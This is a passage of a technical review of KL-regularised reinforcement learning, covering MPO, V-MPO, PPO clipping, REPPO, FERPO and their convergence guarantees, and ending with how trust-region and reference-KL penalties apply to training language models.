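| KL(q‖π_new) | Loss in the M-step | A forward-KL fit to a target |
| KL(π_old‖π_new) | Limit in the M-step | TRPO's constraint |

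Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that the KL limit in their E-step takes the old and new policies in the opposite order from TRPO's. The order affects the form of the solution, because penalising KL(π_old‖π_new), as in TRPO, would not give an exponential reweighting. For small steps, the two KL divergences are almost equal.

The M-step loss measures distance to q, which includes the old policy as a factor, rather than to the Boltzmann target of soft policy iteration. The loss is also a forward KL, so a partial fit is not guaranteed to improve the policy, for the same reasons that applied to the forward KL in soft policy iteration.

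### What the monotonic-improvement proof covers

Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove their guarantee for a simpler algorithm than the one they run. The simpler one uses exact action values, a fixed penalty weight α instead of the budget ε, and an uninformative prior, which removes the M-step constraint. Its M-step is a single small gradient step on KL(q‖π), averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

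The first result is correct. The reweighted policy q has a return at least as high as the old policy's from every state, even after subtracting the penalties. The proof uses the same monotone operator as the soft improvement theorem, and the result also follows from the gain formula above with τ = 0. However, the agent runs the network fitted to q rather than q itself.

According to the second result, which concerns the fitted network, J(q, π) never falls from one round to the next if the gradient steps are small enough. Even if true, this would not show that the network's own return rises, since J is a lower bound on the return of q. The claim also fails in Switch-Stay. If we start from the uniform policy with α = 1 and train only the probability of staying in state 0, q stays with probability 0.75, so the gradient step raises the policy's probability above 0.5. By the time it reaches 0.6,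 the new J from state 0 has dropped from 9.97 to 9.72, and smaller steps lower it too.

This happens because q favours staying in state 0 based on the old policy's values, while J is calculated for an agent that acts according to q at every step. Such an agent remains in state 1 much longer, so it would do better to leave state 0. The last part of the proof does not account for this because it computes the value of q with the state transitions of π. (The network's own return happens to rise in this example, from 4.5 to 5.2.) The guarantee for the exact reweighted policy still holds.

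### The 2018 experiments

The case for MPO was therefore mainly empirical. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested it on 18 simulated control tasks, using the same hyperparameters throughout and ten random seeds per task. On average, MPO reached its best performance in fewer than 1,000 trajectories, or about a million samples. In several tasks PPO took about ten times as long. On a harder obstacle course for a two-legged walker, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to match the performance PPO reached after about a million.

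Much of that advantage comes from reusing old data, which PPO cannot do. A better test of the KL constraint is a variant that kept Retrace and the replay buffer but replaced the constraint with an entropy bonus of fixed weight. It performed well when the weight suited the task, but no single weight worked reliably across tasks. Another variant represented q directly with a neural network, so it needed no M-step. It ended up almost as good but learned more slowly because it needed a tighter KL limit.

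MPO was less impressive on five Atari games with the same KL settings. It equalled the best earlier method, C51, on Pong, but scored 360 on Breakout, where C51 had scored 748.

### Relative entropy policy search and V-MPO

Relative entropy policy search used exponential reweighting before MPO did. It limited the change in the joint distribution of states and actions, so its solution reweights both. MPO keeps the state distribution fixed and reweights only the actions within each state. Abdolmaleki and colleagues consider this the crucial difference, because the agent can then use the critic to compare many actions in one state without trying them in the environment.

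*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) partly returns to the older form. It learns from fresh data, and its critic estimates only state values. It estimates the advantage of the one action the agent took in each state, and weights each state-action pair in the batch by exp(A/η), normalised over the whole batch. So a state where the agent did much better than expected counts for more in the fit than a state where it did about as well as expected. V-MPO also discards the half of the batch with the lowest advantages, which Song and colleagues found improved learning substantially.

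V-MPO keeps both KL limits. Without the limit on the network, the agent learned poorly on a task where a simulated humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom had to jump over gaps using camera images. Earlier attempts to use relative entropy policy search with neural networks lacked this limit and had gone badly. In 2019, V-MPO without an entropy bonus beat the published scores for a single agent trained on all 57 Atari games. On continuous control, it reached higher final scores than MPO and soft actor-critic but needed far more data.

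### Natural gradients, mirror descent and Trust-PCL

Several methods with different derivations make the combined update, or something close to it.

When a softmax policy has a separate parameter for each state and action, a natural policy gradient step multiplies each probability by the exponential of its soft advantage times a step size, then normalises. With a step size of 1/(τ + λ), the result is proportional to

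π_old exp((Q_old − τ log π_old)/(τ + λ)) = π_old^(λ/(τ+λ)) exp(Q_old/(τ + λ))

which is B_λ. A smaller step size means a larger λ.

Mirror descent improves a linear approximation to the objective while penalising distance from the current point. If the distance is KL(π‖π_old) and the linear part is the expected action value, the update is B_λ with τ = 0. Adding an entropy term with weight τ gives the update for τ > 0. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) uses this form to classify algorithms by their values of λ and τ. It places soft actor-critic and soft Q-learning at λ = 0, and TRPO and MPO at τ = 0. These matches are loose, since TRPO, for example, uses a hard constraint instead of a penalty, and measures KL(π_old‖π).

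Trust-PCL, which Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies both terms to the whole future instead of to one step. If the agent pays the penalty at every later step too, the best policy and its value V satisfy

V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + λ log π_old(a | s) − (τ + λ) log π(a | s)

This equation is the logarithm of both sides of the formula for B_λ. It must hold for every action, whichever policy chose it, so the agent can learn from old data by reducing the squared difference between the two sides.

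### Soft Q-learning as a policy gradient method

Q-learning adjusts action values to fit observed returns, and policy gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly. With an entropy bonus, the two methods make the same expected update. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) proves this in general, and the example of a single choice with reward r shows why.

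Any set of action values q defines a Boltzmann policy π and a value v = τ log Σ exp(q/τ), with q(a) = v + τ log π(a). Now take the gradient of the squared error ½(q(a) − r)², with actions drawn from π:

E[ (∇v + τ∇log π(a))(v + τ log π(a) − r) ]

The ∇log π part equals −τ times the policy gradient, which is the gradient of E[r] + τH(π). The v inside this part has no effect because ∇log π averages to zero. The ∇v part is the gradient of ½(v − E[r] − τH(π))², the usual loss for training a state-value critic, with the policy's expected reward and entropy held fixed. A descent step on the Q-learning loss therefore improves the policy and trains the critic at the same time.

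The equivalence holds only on average and only if the current policy chooses the actions, so it does not cover Q-learning from old data. It also fixes the weight of the critic's loss relative to the policy's at 1/τ. At the usual τ = 0.01 for Atari games, this weight is 100. Schulman and colleagues normally used 0.5, and both methods became unstable at the higher weight.

They also connect Q-learning to the natural gradient. If the state values stay fixed and the agent moves its action values only part of the way to the new estimates, the regression matches a natural gradient step. Moving them a fraction τ/(τ + λ) of the way gives the combined update. So averaging new action values with old ones is another way to penalise moving away from the old policy.

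An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty against the uniform policy plus a constant, log |A|, at each step. The constant is harmless if the task goes on forever, but when episodes can end, it rewards the agent for making them last. In one of their experiments, on Atari games, soft Q-learning with the bonus did slightly better than standard Q-learning, and with the penalty it did worse.

### How fast do penalised updates converge?

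With exact values and τ > 0, the error falls geometrically. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* proves that each update multiplies the bound on the largest error in the soft Q-function by

1 − (1 − γ)τ/(τ + λ)

This is the earlier factor for partial steps, 1 − (1 − γ)C, with C = τ/(τ + λ). At γ = 0.9, reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes 459 updates with λ = 9τ and 44 with λ = 0.

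Vieillard and colleagues study a scheme that takes less computation because it applies the Bellman operator once after each policy update instead of evaluating the policy fully. The evaluation includes both the entropy and the KL penalty. Without errors, their bound eventually shrinks at a rate set by the larger of γ and λ/(τ + λ). With γ = 0.9 and λ = τ, this rate is a factor of 0.9 per update, compared with 0.95 from the formula above.

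Without entropy, the bound of Vieillard and colleagues is weaker, falling only as 1/k after k updates. They compare this with *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* by Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2020), who proved a rate of 1/√k for a variant of TRPO and 1/k when they added entropy regularisation. Plain value iteration, which has no penalty, converges at the rate γᵏ. Speed of convergence is therefore not a reason to use a KL penalty when the values are exact.

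### Why a KL penalty averages errors

The argument for the penalty appears once each evaluation contains an error. With τ = 0 and a uniform initial policy, the updates multiply together, and the next policy is

π_{k+1} ∝ exp((q₀ + q₁ + … + q_k)/λ)

where q_j is the estimate of the action values after update j. The policy depends on the sum of all past estimates, so an error that is positive in one round and negative in another largely cancels. A greedy policy depends only on the latest estimate, errors included.

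Vieillard and colleagues turn this into a bound. If εⱼ is the error in round j, the final policy's largest shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) · max |(1/k) Σ εⱼ| + 4/(1 − γ) · v/k

where v is the largest possible value, including a term for λ, and the maximum is over states and actions. The standard bound for value iteration has 2γ/(1 − γ)² in front, and it averages the sizes of the errors instead of the errors themselves. At γ = 0.9, errors of size 1 in every round leave that bound at 180 forever. If their average over 100 rounds is 0.1, as it typically would be for one action value with independent errors, the first term of the new bound is 2. If the errors never cancel, it is 20.

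Adding an entropy bonus turns the plain average of the errors into a moving average that gives old errors less and less weight. This moving average does not shrink to zero, because recent errors always count. If the errors are independent with variance 1, its variance is (1 − β)/(1 + β), where β = λ/(τ + λ) as before, which is about 0.05 at λ = 9τ. With a larger λ, the algorithm filters out more noise but takes longer to reach the soft optimum.

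The penalty cannot remove an error that keeps the same sign, such as a critic that always overrates one action. The proof also assumes that the agent adopts each target exactly, which a neural network cannot do. Vieillard and colleagues tested whether the penalties still help without exact updates by adding them to DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and the Atari game Asterix, the penalised versions beat plain DQN over a wide range of settings, usually with medium to large β.

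In those two tasks, the best results with a KL penalty alone were about as good as with both terms, and Vieillard and colleagues suggest that entropy may be unnecessary. But when Sanokowski and colleagues removed the entropy term from FERPO and kept the KL penalty, its average return on a walking task for a simulated humanoid robot fell from 34.8 to 30.3. The averaging argument doesn't predict either result, because it covers how errors build up but not exploration.

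## Do practical algorithms keep the guarantee?

None of the standard algorithms keeps the guarantee that motivated it. Soft actor-critic, TRPO and PPO each replace some of the theory's conditions with approximations that are cheaper to compute:

| Condition in the theory | Soft actor-critic | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values for the old policy | Learned critic | Advantages estimated from samples | Advantages estimated from samples |
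| Divergence from the Boltzmann target falls in every state | Gradient steps on an average over past states | No target | No target |
| Limited distance from the old policy in every state | No limit | Limit on the average KL | Clipped objective |
| Penalty weight calculated from γ and the largest advantage | No penalty | Fixed budget δ | Fixed clipping range |

Soft actor-critic has no trust region because the soft improvement theorem holds without one when the values are exact. When the values are estimated, only experiments can show how often an update helps.

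### What soft actor-critic approximates

Soft actor-critic alternates between partial evaluation and partial improvement. The agent draws a batch of past transitions from a replay buffer, typically 256 of them, and moves the critic's estimate Q̂(s, a) towards

r + γ(Q̂(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′ | s′))

where a′ is a new action from the current policy. This is one sampled application of the soft Bellman operator, which would need many applications to converge. The agent then takes a gradient step to reduce the average of τ log π(a | s) − Q̂(s, a), which is τ times the reverse KL to the estimated target, apart from a constant.

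The actor tends to find actions that the critic overrates, so the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. By design, this makes the values too low, usually by different amounts for different actions, which distorts the target.

Practical algorithms also weight states differently from the theory. The gain identity weights states by how often the new policy visits them, while the replay buffer contains states visited by many earlier policies. An update can therefore reduce the average divergence over the buffer and still lower the soft return, even with a perfect critic.

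### How PPO's clipping works

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017 as a cheaper successor to TRPO. TRPO has to calculate how the KL divergence curves in order to find its step, while PPO takes ordinary gradient steps. Let w = π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s) be the probability ratio for a sampled action and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

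where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is usually 0.2. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, set out what happens to each sample's gradient:

| Ratio w | Advantage | Gradient from this sample |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Either sign | Same as without clipping |
| Above 1.2 | Positive | Zero |
| Below 0.8 | Negative | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | Negative | Same as without clipping, reduces w |
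| Below 0.8 | Positive | Same as without clipping, increases w |

Clipping removes the incentive to keep moving in a direction that already looks good, but leaves the agent free to correct a move in the wrong direction.

### Why clipping does not bound the KL divergence

A zero gradient stops a sample from pushing the policy further but doesn't bring the policy back. In state 1 of Switch-Stay, the uniform policy's ratios stay within the clipping range if the new probability of staying is between 0.4 and 0.6. The first gradient step starts at w = 1, where clipping has no effect. If the agent adjusts the log-odds of staying with a step size of 1, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.67. With a step size of 5, it goes to 0.97, and KL(π_old‖π_new) is 1.15. In both cases the gradient is then zero for both actions, so the policy stays there. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*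 (2024) makes the general point that an update can go arbitrarily far outside the clipping range and never return. In a neural network, gradients from other samples can also push a ratio further out after its own gradient has vanished.

Keeping the ratio of every action between 0.8 and 1.2 would be a real trust region. Total variation would be at most 0.1, and KL(π_old‖π_new) at most −log 0.8 = 0.22. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that bounded ratios would limit total variation, the distance that TRPO's guarantee relies on. But PPO computes ratios only for the actions it sampled, usually one per state when actions are continuous.

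*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that the KL divergence can be unbounded even if the sampled action's probability ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent has sampled only the first. The new policy can raise that action's probability to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, and divide the remaining 0.4 between the other two in any way. As the third action's probability approaches zero, KL(π_old‖π_new) grows without limit.

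Colletti and Holzinger also prove that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose weight varies between samples. The weight is −wA where clipping removes the gradient and zero everywhere else. On five simulated robots the two versions had indistinguishable training curves, as the identity implies. However, −wA is negative whenever the advantage A is positive, and a penalty with a negative weight rewards divergence. The weight only cancels the sample's gradient and doesn't push the policy back towards the old one, so the identity doesn't make clipping a trust region.

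### Do policy-gradient methods follow their theory?

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared PPO and TRPO with the theory behind them on simulated robots. The theory assumes that the agent can estimate the surrogate's gradient. Standard implementations used about 2,000 state-action pairs for each estimate, and the paper compared these estimates with a near-exact gradient from ten million pairs. The estimates agreed poorly in direction with the near-exact gradient, and the agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative, although the agents kept improving.

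The value networks fitted their training targets well, but on Walker2d their predictions differed from the true values by about 50%. This error is less harmful than it sounds because PPO and TRPO use state values mainly as a baseline to subtract from observed returns, and a wrong baseline adds noise without favouring any action. Agents trained with these poor baselines still earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without a baseline.

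The researchers also moved the policy along each update's direction and measured both the surrogate and the true return. Early in training the two matched, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better, so the mismatch was mostly due to a lack of data. PPO's step directions still led to lower return with the larger samples.

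### How much of PPO's advantage comes from clipping?

PPO usually scored higher than TRPO, and many researchers credited clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained nine changes that the TRPO code lacked. Among them were rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations, a different way of initialising the networks, and lowering the learning rate during training. They trained PPO without these extras and TRPO with them, using at least 80 agents for each average:

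| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without the extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the extras to TRPO closed about half its gap to standard PPO on Walker2d and 90% of it on Hopper. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice of algorithm, and the averages support this. Their further claim that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect is too strong, because on Humanoid PPO was clearly better without the extras and TRPO was clearly better with them.

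The last row needs similar care. PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid and slightly worse on Hopper. On Walker2d it scored 13% lower, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The comparison also favored the version without clipping, because the researchers searched for its best combination of extras but used a fixed combination for standard PPO.

Engstrom and colleagues also measured the size of the updates. On Humanoid, PPO's largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed small. They attribute this more to how the agent optimises the objective, including its learning rate, than to the objective itself. A follow-up, *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), found that PPO without clipping also kept the average KL small on eight tasks, provided the learning rate was small. TRPO met its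 constraint almost by design, but the plain version worked best with KL limits between 0.04 and 0.13, well above the 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues had used.

These experiments do not show that clipping is useless. According to Colletti and Holzinger's review, Andrychowicz and colleagues later studied more than 250,000 agents and recommended clipping over four other objectives, but they did not test a KL penalty on its own. The review also reports that Hsu and colleagues found a KL penalty worked as well as clipping or better outside the usual robot benchmarks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm and advises users to monitor the KL divergence even when they clip, because clipping can fail to prevent a destructive update.

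### REPPO

More recent methods combine an entropy bonus with an explicit KL limit. Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, introduced REPPO, which learns from fresh data as PPO does but trains a soft Q-function like soft actor-critic's. Its loss in each sampled state has two cases:

- If the estimated KL(π_old‖π_new) is below 0.1, minimise τ log π_new(a | s) − Q̂(s, a).
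- Otherwise, minimise λ KL(π_old‖π_new).

REPPO moves the policy towards the Boltzmann target until it is too far from the old policy, and then moves it back. PPO's clipping has no mechanism for moving the policy back. REPPO also checks the distance from the old policy separately in each sampled state, whereas TRPO limits the average distance across states.

The algorithm adjusts τ to maintain a chosen average entropy and λ to maintain the KL limit. (The printed update for λ has a sign error and would weaken the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit.) Tuning them together matters because a nearly deterministic policy can hardly change without a large KL divergence, so if the entropy collapsed, the KL limit would stop almost all learning.

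Even if every state met the limit exactly, the trust-region theorem would not guarantee improvement. At γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.1, the penalty is 1,980 times the largest advantage, while the surrogate gain is at most about 45 times the largest advantage. The limit of 0.1 comes from experiments, and another set of robot simulations, IsaacLab, required a lower limit of 0.01.

Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO on 23 control tasks and eight manipulation tasks, with 20 runs of each. On the control tasks, its normalised return was about 33% higher than PPO's in similar computing time. About four in five REPPO runs reached 90% of the best performance and never again fell below that level, roughly 40 percentage points more than for PPO. This measure is closer to the theoretical guarantee than a high final score is, because monotonic improvement would rule out such falls.

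### What happens without the KL constraint?

Voelcker and colleagues removed one component of REPPO at a time: the KL constraint, the critic's special loss function, the normalisation of its layers, and an extra prediction task. Performance fell below PPO's only when they removed the KL constraint. This held with batches of 131,072 and 32,768 transitions. Thilges and colleagues' diffusion policies also lost much of their return without a trust region when trained only on fresh data.

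This is the most direct evidence for limiting the distance from the old policy, although the need may be unusually strong in REPPO. With the larger batch, REPPO makes 512 updates before it collects new data, so an unconstrained policy can drift into states and actions where the critic is wrong. When the researchers increased the batch size and the number of updates together, REPPO improved with every increase, while PPO did best with small and medium batches. They suggest that many updates on the same batch make PPO's probability ratios noisier and that clipping can then stop it from learning.

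A KL constraint can also keep data useful for longer. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this effect in a method that trains several policies. On a task where a simulated hand turns an object, the earlier method SAPG had an effective sample size of 2% of its data, meaning that a few samples with very large probability ratios dominated the update. Adding a KL constraint raised this to 76–94%, and returns were higher at every constraint strength tested. This is indirect evidence for single-policy methods, because one policy's successive updates may not behave like an ensemble.

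*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) changes the training data to suit the next policy, as an alternative to conservative updates, which keep that policy close to the existing data. On simulated robots, its best variant scored a median of 1% more than PPO, but the method could do worse where PPO's policy was almost deterministic. Keeping successive policies close may therefore be only one way to make the data and the policy match.

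### FERPO

FERPO, which Sanokowski and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the combined target B_λ from the previous section. For each state, it draws K actions from the old policy and gives each one a weight proportional to

exp( (Q̂(s, a) − τ log π_old(a | s))/(τ + λ) )

FERPO then trains the policy to make the highly weighted actions more likely, which is a forward-KL fit. This needs only the values of Q̂, whereas REPPO follows the slope of Q̂ with respect to the action, which can be wrong even when the critic predicts values well.

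The algorithm chooses λ by monitoring the effective sample size, 1/(K Σ w²), where w now stands for the normalised weights. This is 1 when all the weights are equal and 1/K when one action has all the weight. If it falls below a target, the algorithm raises λ, which flattens the weights. Sanokowski and colleagues prove that a high effective sample size also limits the distance between the new and old policies, as long as the fit doesn't increase the forward KL. But the limit is loose: at the target of 0.65 that they used for humanoid locomotion, it allows a total variation of up to 0.93, out of a possible 1.

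The weights also depend on which actions the agent samples. Sanokowski and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional problem where the policy sits near the worse of two reward peaks. The exact update moves the policy towards the better peak. With 1,024 actions sampled from the old policy, the estimated update did so in only 26% of trials, because the samples rarely reached the better peak. Sampling from a distribution twice as wide raised the share to 99%.

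They compared FERPO with other methods on 22 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, four walking tasks for humanoid robots and eight manipulation tasks. Each agent had about 50 million steps, and the scores average the middle half of the results:

| Method | DeepMind Control return | Humanoid locomotion return | Manipulation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPO | 897.7 | 33.22 | 95.7% |
| REPPO | 891.0 | 34.63 | 95.5% |
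| FastTD3 | 890.6 | not tested | not tested |
| PPO | 542.8 | not tested | 84.6% |

On DeepMind Control, FERPO and REPPO both score far higher than PPO, even though the PPO figure is for the better of two versions (the other scored 309.8). FERPO's lead over REPPO there is inconclusive, because the interval for the difference, −6.9 to 20.7, includes zero. REPPO's lead on humanoid locomotion is clear.

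### What the comparisons with PPO cannot separate

REPPO and FERPO differ from PPO in more than their entropy bonuses and KL limits. Their critics estimate action values, while PPO's critic estimates only state values. Both methods also use a different critic loss and an extra prediction task. The gap of about 350 points between FERPO and PPO therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of combining entropy with a trust region. The baseline scores came from the REPPO experiments, and Sanokowski and colleagues chose the best PPO and FastTD3 settings after seeing the results.

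FastTD3, a faster version of TD3, matched both methods on DeepMind Control even though it has neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. But it depends on a large replay buffer, and it performed much worse when Voelcker and colleagues shrank that buffer to the size of REPPO's. Entropy and a trust region may be most useful to agents that cannot store much old data.

Voelcker and colleagues also put PPO's clipped objective into REPPO and kept the entropy and KL tuning. This version performed slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Noisy gradients interfered with the automatic tuning, so the test is imperfect, but it suggests that the entropy and KL constraints add little without an update that uses the learned action values.

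The evidence for entropy is more direct. In the humanoid walking test described in the previous section, removing the entropy term cut FERPO's return by 13%, so the KL penalty did not make up for its absence. Sanokowski and colleagues did not test entropy without a trust region. On two other tasks, they compared choosing λ by the effective sample size with choosing it by the KL divergence itself, and neither method gave consistently higher returns.

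The critic had a larger effect. On the same walking task, halving the width of a small critic network from 124 to 62 units cut FERPO's return from 23.0 to 6.3 and REPPO's from 22.1 to 4.2, though each setting had only two runs. On a task with sparse rewards, FERPO's return rose from 99 to 325 when it scored actions by simulating one step and adding the true reward to a learned value of the next state. This required 17 times as many simulated transitions, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

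### Adding a trust region to soft actor-critic

Shang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic*, added a penalty on KL(π_new‖π_old) to soft actor-critic. The actor then minimises its reverse KL to the combined target B_λ. They used τ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 on all four tasks and report the highest average return over five runs:

| Task | Soft actor-critic | With the KL penalty |
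|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,053 | 11,673 |
| Walker2d | 2,711 | 4,106 |
| Ant | 5,229 | 5,538 |
| Hopper | 3,037 | 3,458 |

The improvement was between 6% and 14% on three tasks and 51% on Walker2d, where the results of ordinary soft actor-critic varied greatly between runs. Of the values of λ tested on Walker2d, which ranged from 0.005 to 50, 0.5 worked best. Smaller values led to worse policies, and larger ones stalled learning.

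The experiment doesn't isolate the trust region, because Shang and colleagues include the KL penalty in the critic's targets as well as the actor's loss. The penalty's effect also depends on how often the agent copies the old policy. Their pseudocode copies it before each batch, then updates the networks for every transition in the batch, so the current policy can move away from that copy. If the agent took only one gradient step per batch, as soft actor-critic normally does, the two policies would be identical when it calculated the step. The penalty would then have no effect on average, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there. To limit drift over many updates, the agent would have to keep the same copy for longer.

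## How does the theory apply to training language models?

A language model is a policy that chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training it by reinforcement learning can involve two KL divergences, one to a fixed reference model and one to the policy that generated the latest data. A penalty on the divergence to the reference model changes which policy is best, while a limit on the other divergence only restricts how far each update can move the policy.

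### A language model as a policy

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the environment adds no randomness. The reward often comes only after the last token. It may come from a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response, or from an automatic check of a maths answer or a program. Responses have a maximum length, so training usually uses no discounting (γ = 1).

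Three policies are involved:

- The reference model π_ref never changes. It is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.
- The old policy π_old generated the current batch of responses.
- The new policy π_new is the one in training.

All three are the same at the start. After a thousand updates, π_new may still be close to π_old while both are far from π_ref. A version of PPO that Brown and colleagues describe has all three in one objective:

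E[ wA − λ KL(π_old‖π_new) − τ KL(π_new‖π_ref) ]

Here w is the probability ratio between the new and old policies, and A is the estimated advantage. The λ term resets to zero with each new batch, because π_old is set to π_new, but the τ term does not.

### The best policy under a reference penalty

Suppose we treat a whole response y to a prompt x as a single action. The agent then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − τ KL(π(· | x)‖π_ref(· | x))

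where R is the reward. Papers on language models often write β for the weight τ. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/τ), summed over all responses. The earlier single-state argument gives this formula directly, with the reward in place of Q. Unlike Q, the reward of a complete response doesn't depend on the policy, so the target never moves, and one exact step would finish the training.

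An extra reward of τ multiplies a response's relative probability by e. Suppose correct responses get a reward of 1, others get 0, and the reference model is correct 10% of the time. The best policy is then correct 23% of the time at τ = 1, 94% at τ = 0.2 and over 99.9% at τ = 0.1.

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. We could estimate Z by averaging exp(R/τ) over samples from the reference model, but rare good responses can dominate the average. Suppose one response in a million is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.05, Z is about 486, but a sample of 1,000 responses would almost always contain no correct ones and give an estimate of 1.

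Z cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the difference in their rewards is τ times the difference in their values of log(π*/π_ref). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relation to train a language model on human preferences without reinforcement learning.

An entropy bonus favours a uniform policy, which works badly for language because almost every random string of tokens is nonsense. *TRE* (2026) argues that the problem grows with length. If each token has a probability ε of making the text incoherent, a response of N tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^N. At ε = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 2% for 4,000. In the paper's tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the bonus did more harm when responses could be longer. A penalty for moving away from a trained reference model doesn't encourage such tokens, because the reference model already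 gives them very little probability.

### From whole responses to tokens

A language model produces its probabilities token by token. Without discounting, the KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The token-level problem therefore has the same objective and the same best policy. With the normaliser moved into the exponent, its Boltzmann target in state s is

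B(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q_old(s, a) − v(s))/τ)

where v(s) = τ log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q_old(s, a)/τ). At the optimum, the action value of each token equals the value v of the text that includes it. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response therefore cancels all the values except the first, v(x), and the final reward. The product is π_ref(y | x) exp((R − v(x))/τ), which is the formula for whole responses with v(x) = τ log Z(x).

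The token-level target does move, because Q_old depends on how the old policy will continue the text. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reference model is equally likely to start with A or B, then completes the answer correctly 20% of the time after A and 2% after B. At τ = 0.2, the first exact update from the reference model raises the probability of A from 50% to 71% and makes the second token's probabilities optimal. This makes starting with A worth more, so the second update raises its probability to 89%, which is optimal. In general, exact full steps make the last token's probabilities optimal first, then those of the token before it, and so on, so a response of N tokens needs at most N updates.

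The soft improvement theorem applies to language models, with partial texts as the states. Brown and colleagues prove it for γ < 1 but train with γ = 1. The proof extends easily to γ = 1 when responses have a maximum length N, because applying the Bellman step at most N times then gives the new policy's values exactly, without needing a contraction.

### KL-regularised Q-learning

Their algorithm, KLQ, writes the action value in terms of the policy:

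Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))

The language model supplies π, and an extra output of the same network supplies V. The policy is always the Boltzmann policy for its own Q, so fitting Q to the observed returns also improves the policy. The logarithm is zero at the start of training, so the agent begins as a competent language model, whereas a randomly initialised Q would produce gibberish. KLQ fits Q to returns over many steps because a one-step target would pass the final reward back to earlier steps too slowly.

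Brown and colleagues also prove that moving Q only part of the way to its new estimates matches a PPO-like update with a penalty on KL(π_new‖π_old), much as in the earlier result for soft Q-learning. In their experiments, they moved Q all the way (λ = 0), so they tested a reference penalty without an explicit trust region.

The researchers trained models of about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations. KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, although KLQ at times lagged slightly on conversations. The settings came from an implementation tuned for PPO. The trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model was also similar. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses more often than PPO's at every penalty weight, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, and the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers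 suggest that KLQ's handling of the KL term explains the preference, but they did not test this separately.

### How the trust-region bound grows with length

The TRPO penalty contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is infinite at γ = 1. For responses of at most N tokens, Qi and colleagues derive a replacement:

J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_new) − 2R_max N(N − 1) · max TV²

J is the expected reward, R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward, and the maximum is over all partial texts. The surrogate L is the average of R Σ(wₜ − 1) over responses sampled from the old policy, where R is the response's reward and wₜ is the new policy's probability of token t divided by the old policy's.

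As in the TRPO proof, the surrogate's error comes from departing from the old policy more than once, here at a token and again in the text after it. The change at token t contributes at most 2TV, and the change in the remaining N − t tokens contributes at most 2(N − t)TV. Multiplying these two bounds and summing over t gives 4TV² × N(N − 1)/2, and multiplying that by R_max gives the penalty above. This proof doesn't depend on the incorrect constant in the discounted bound.

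Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how weak this guarantee is. With rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality turns the penalty into N(N − 1) times the largest KL divergence at any token. For a divergence of only 0.0001:

| Response length in tokens | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,677 |
| 16,384 | 26,842 |

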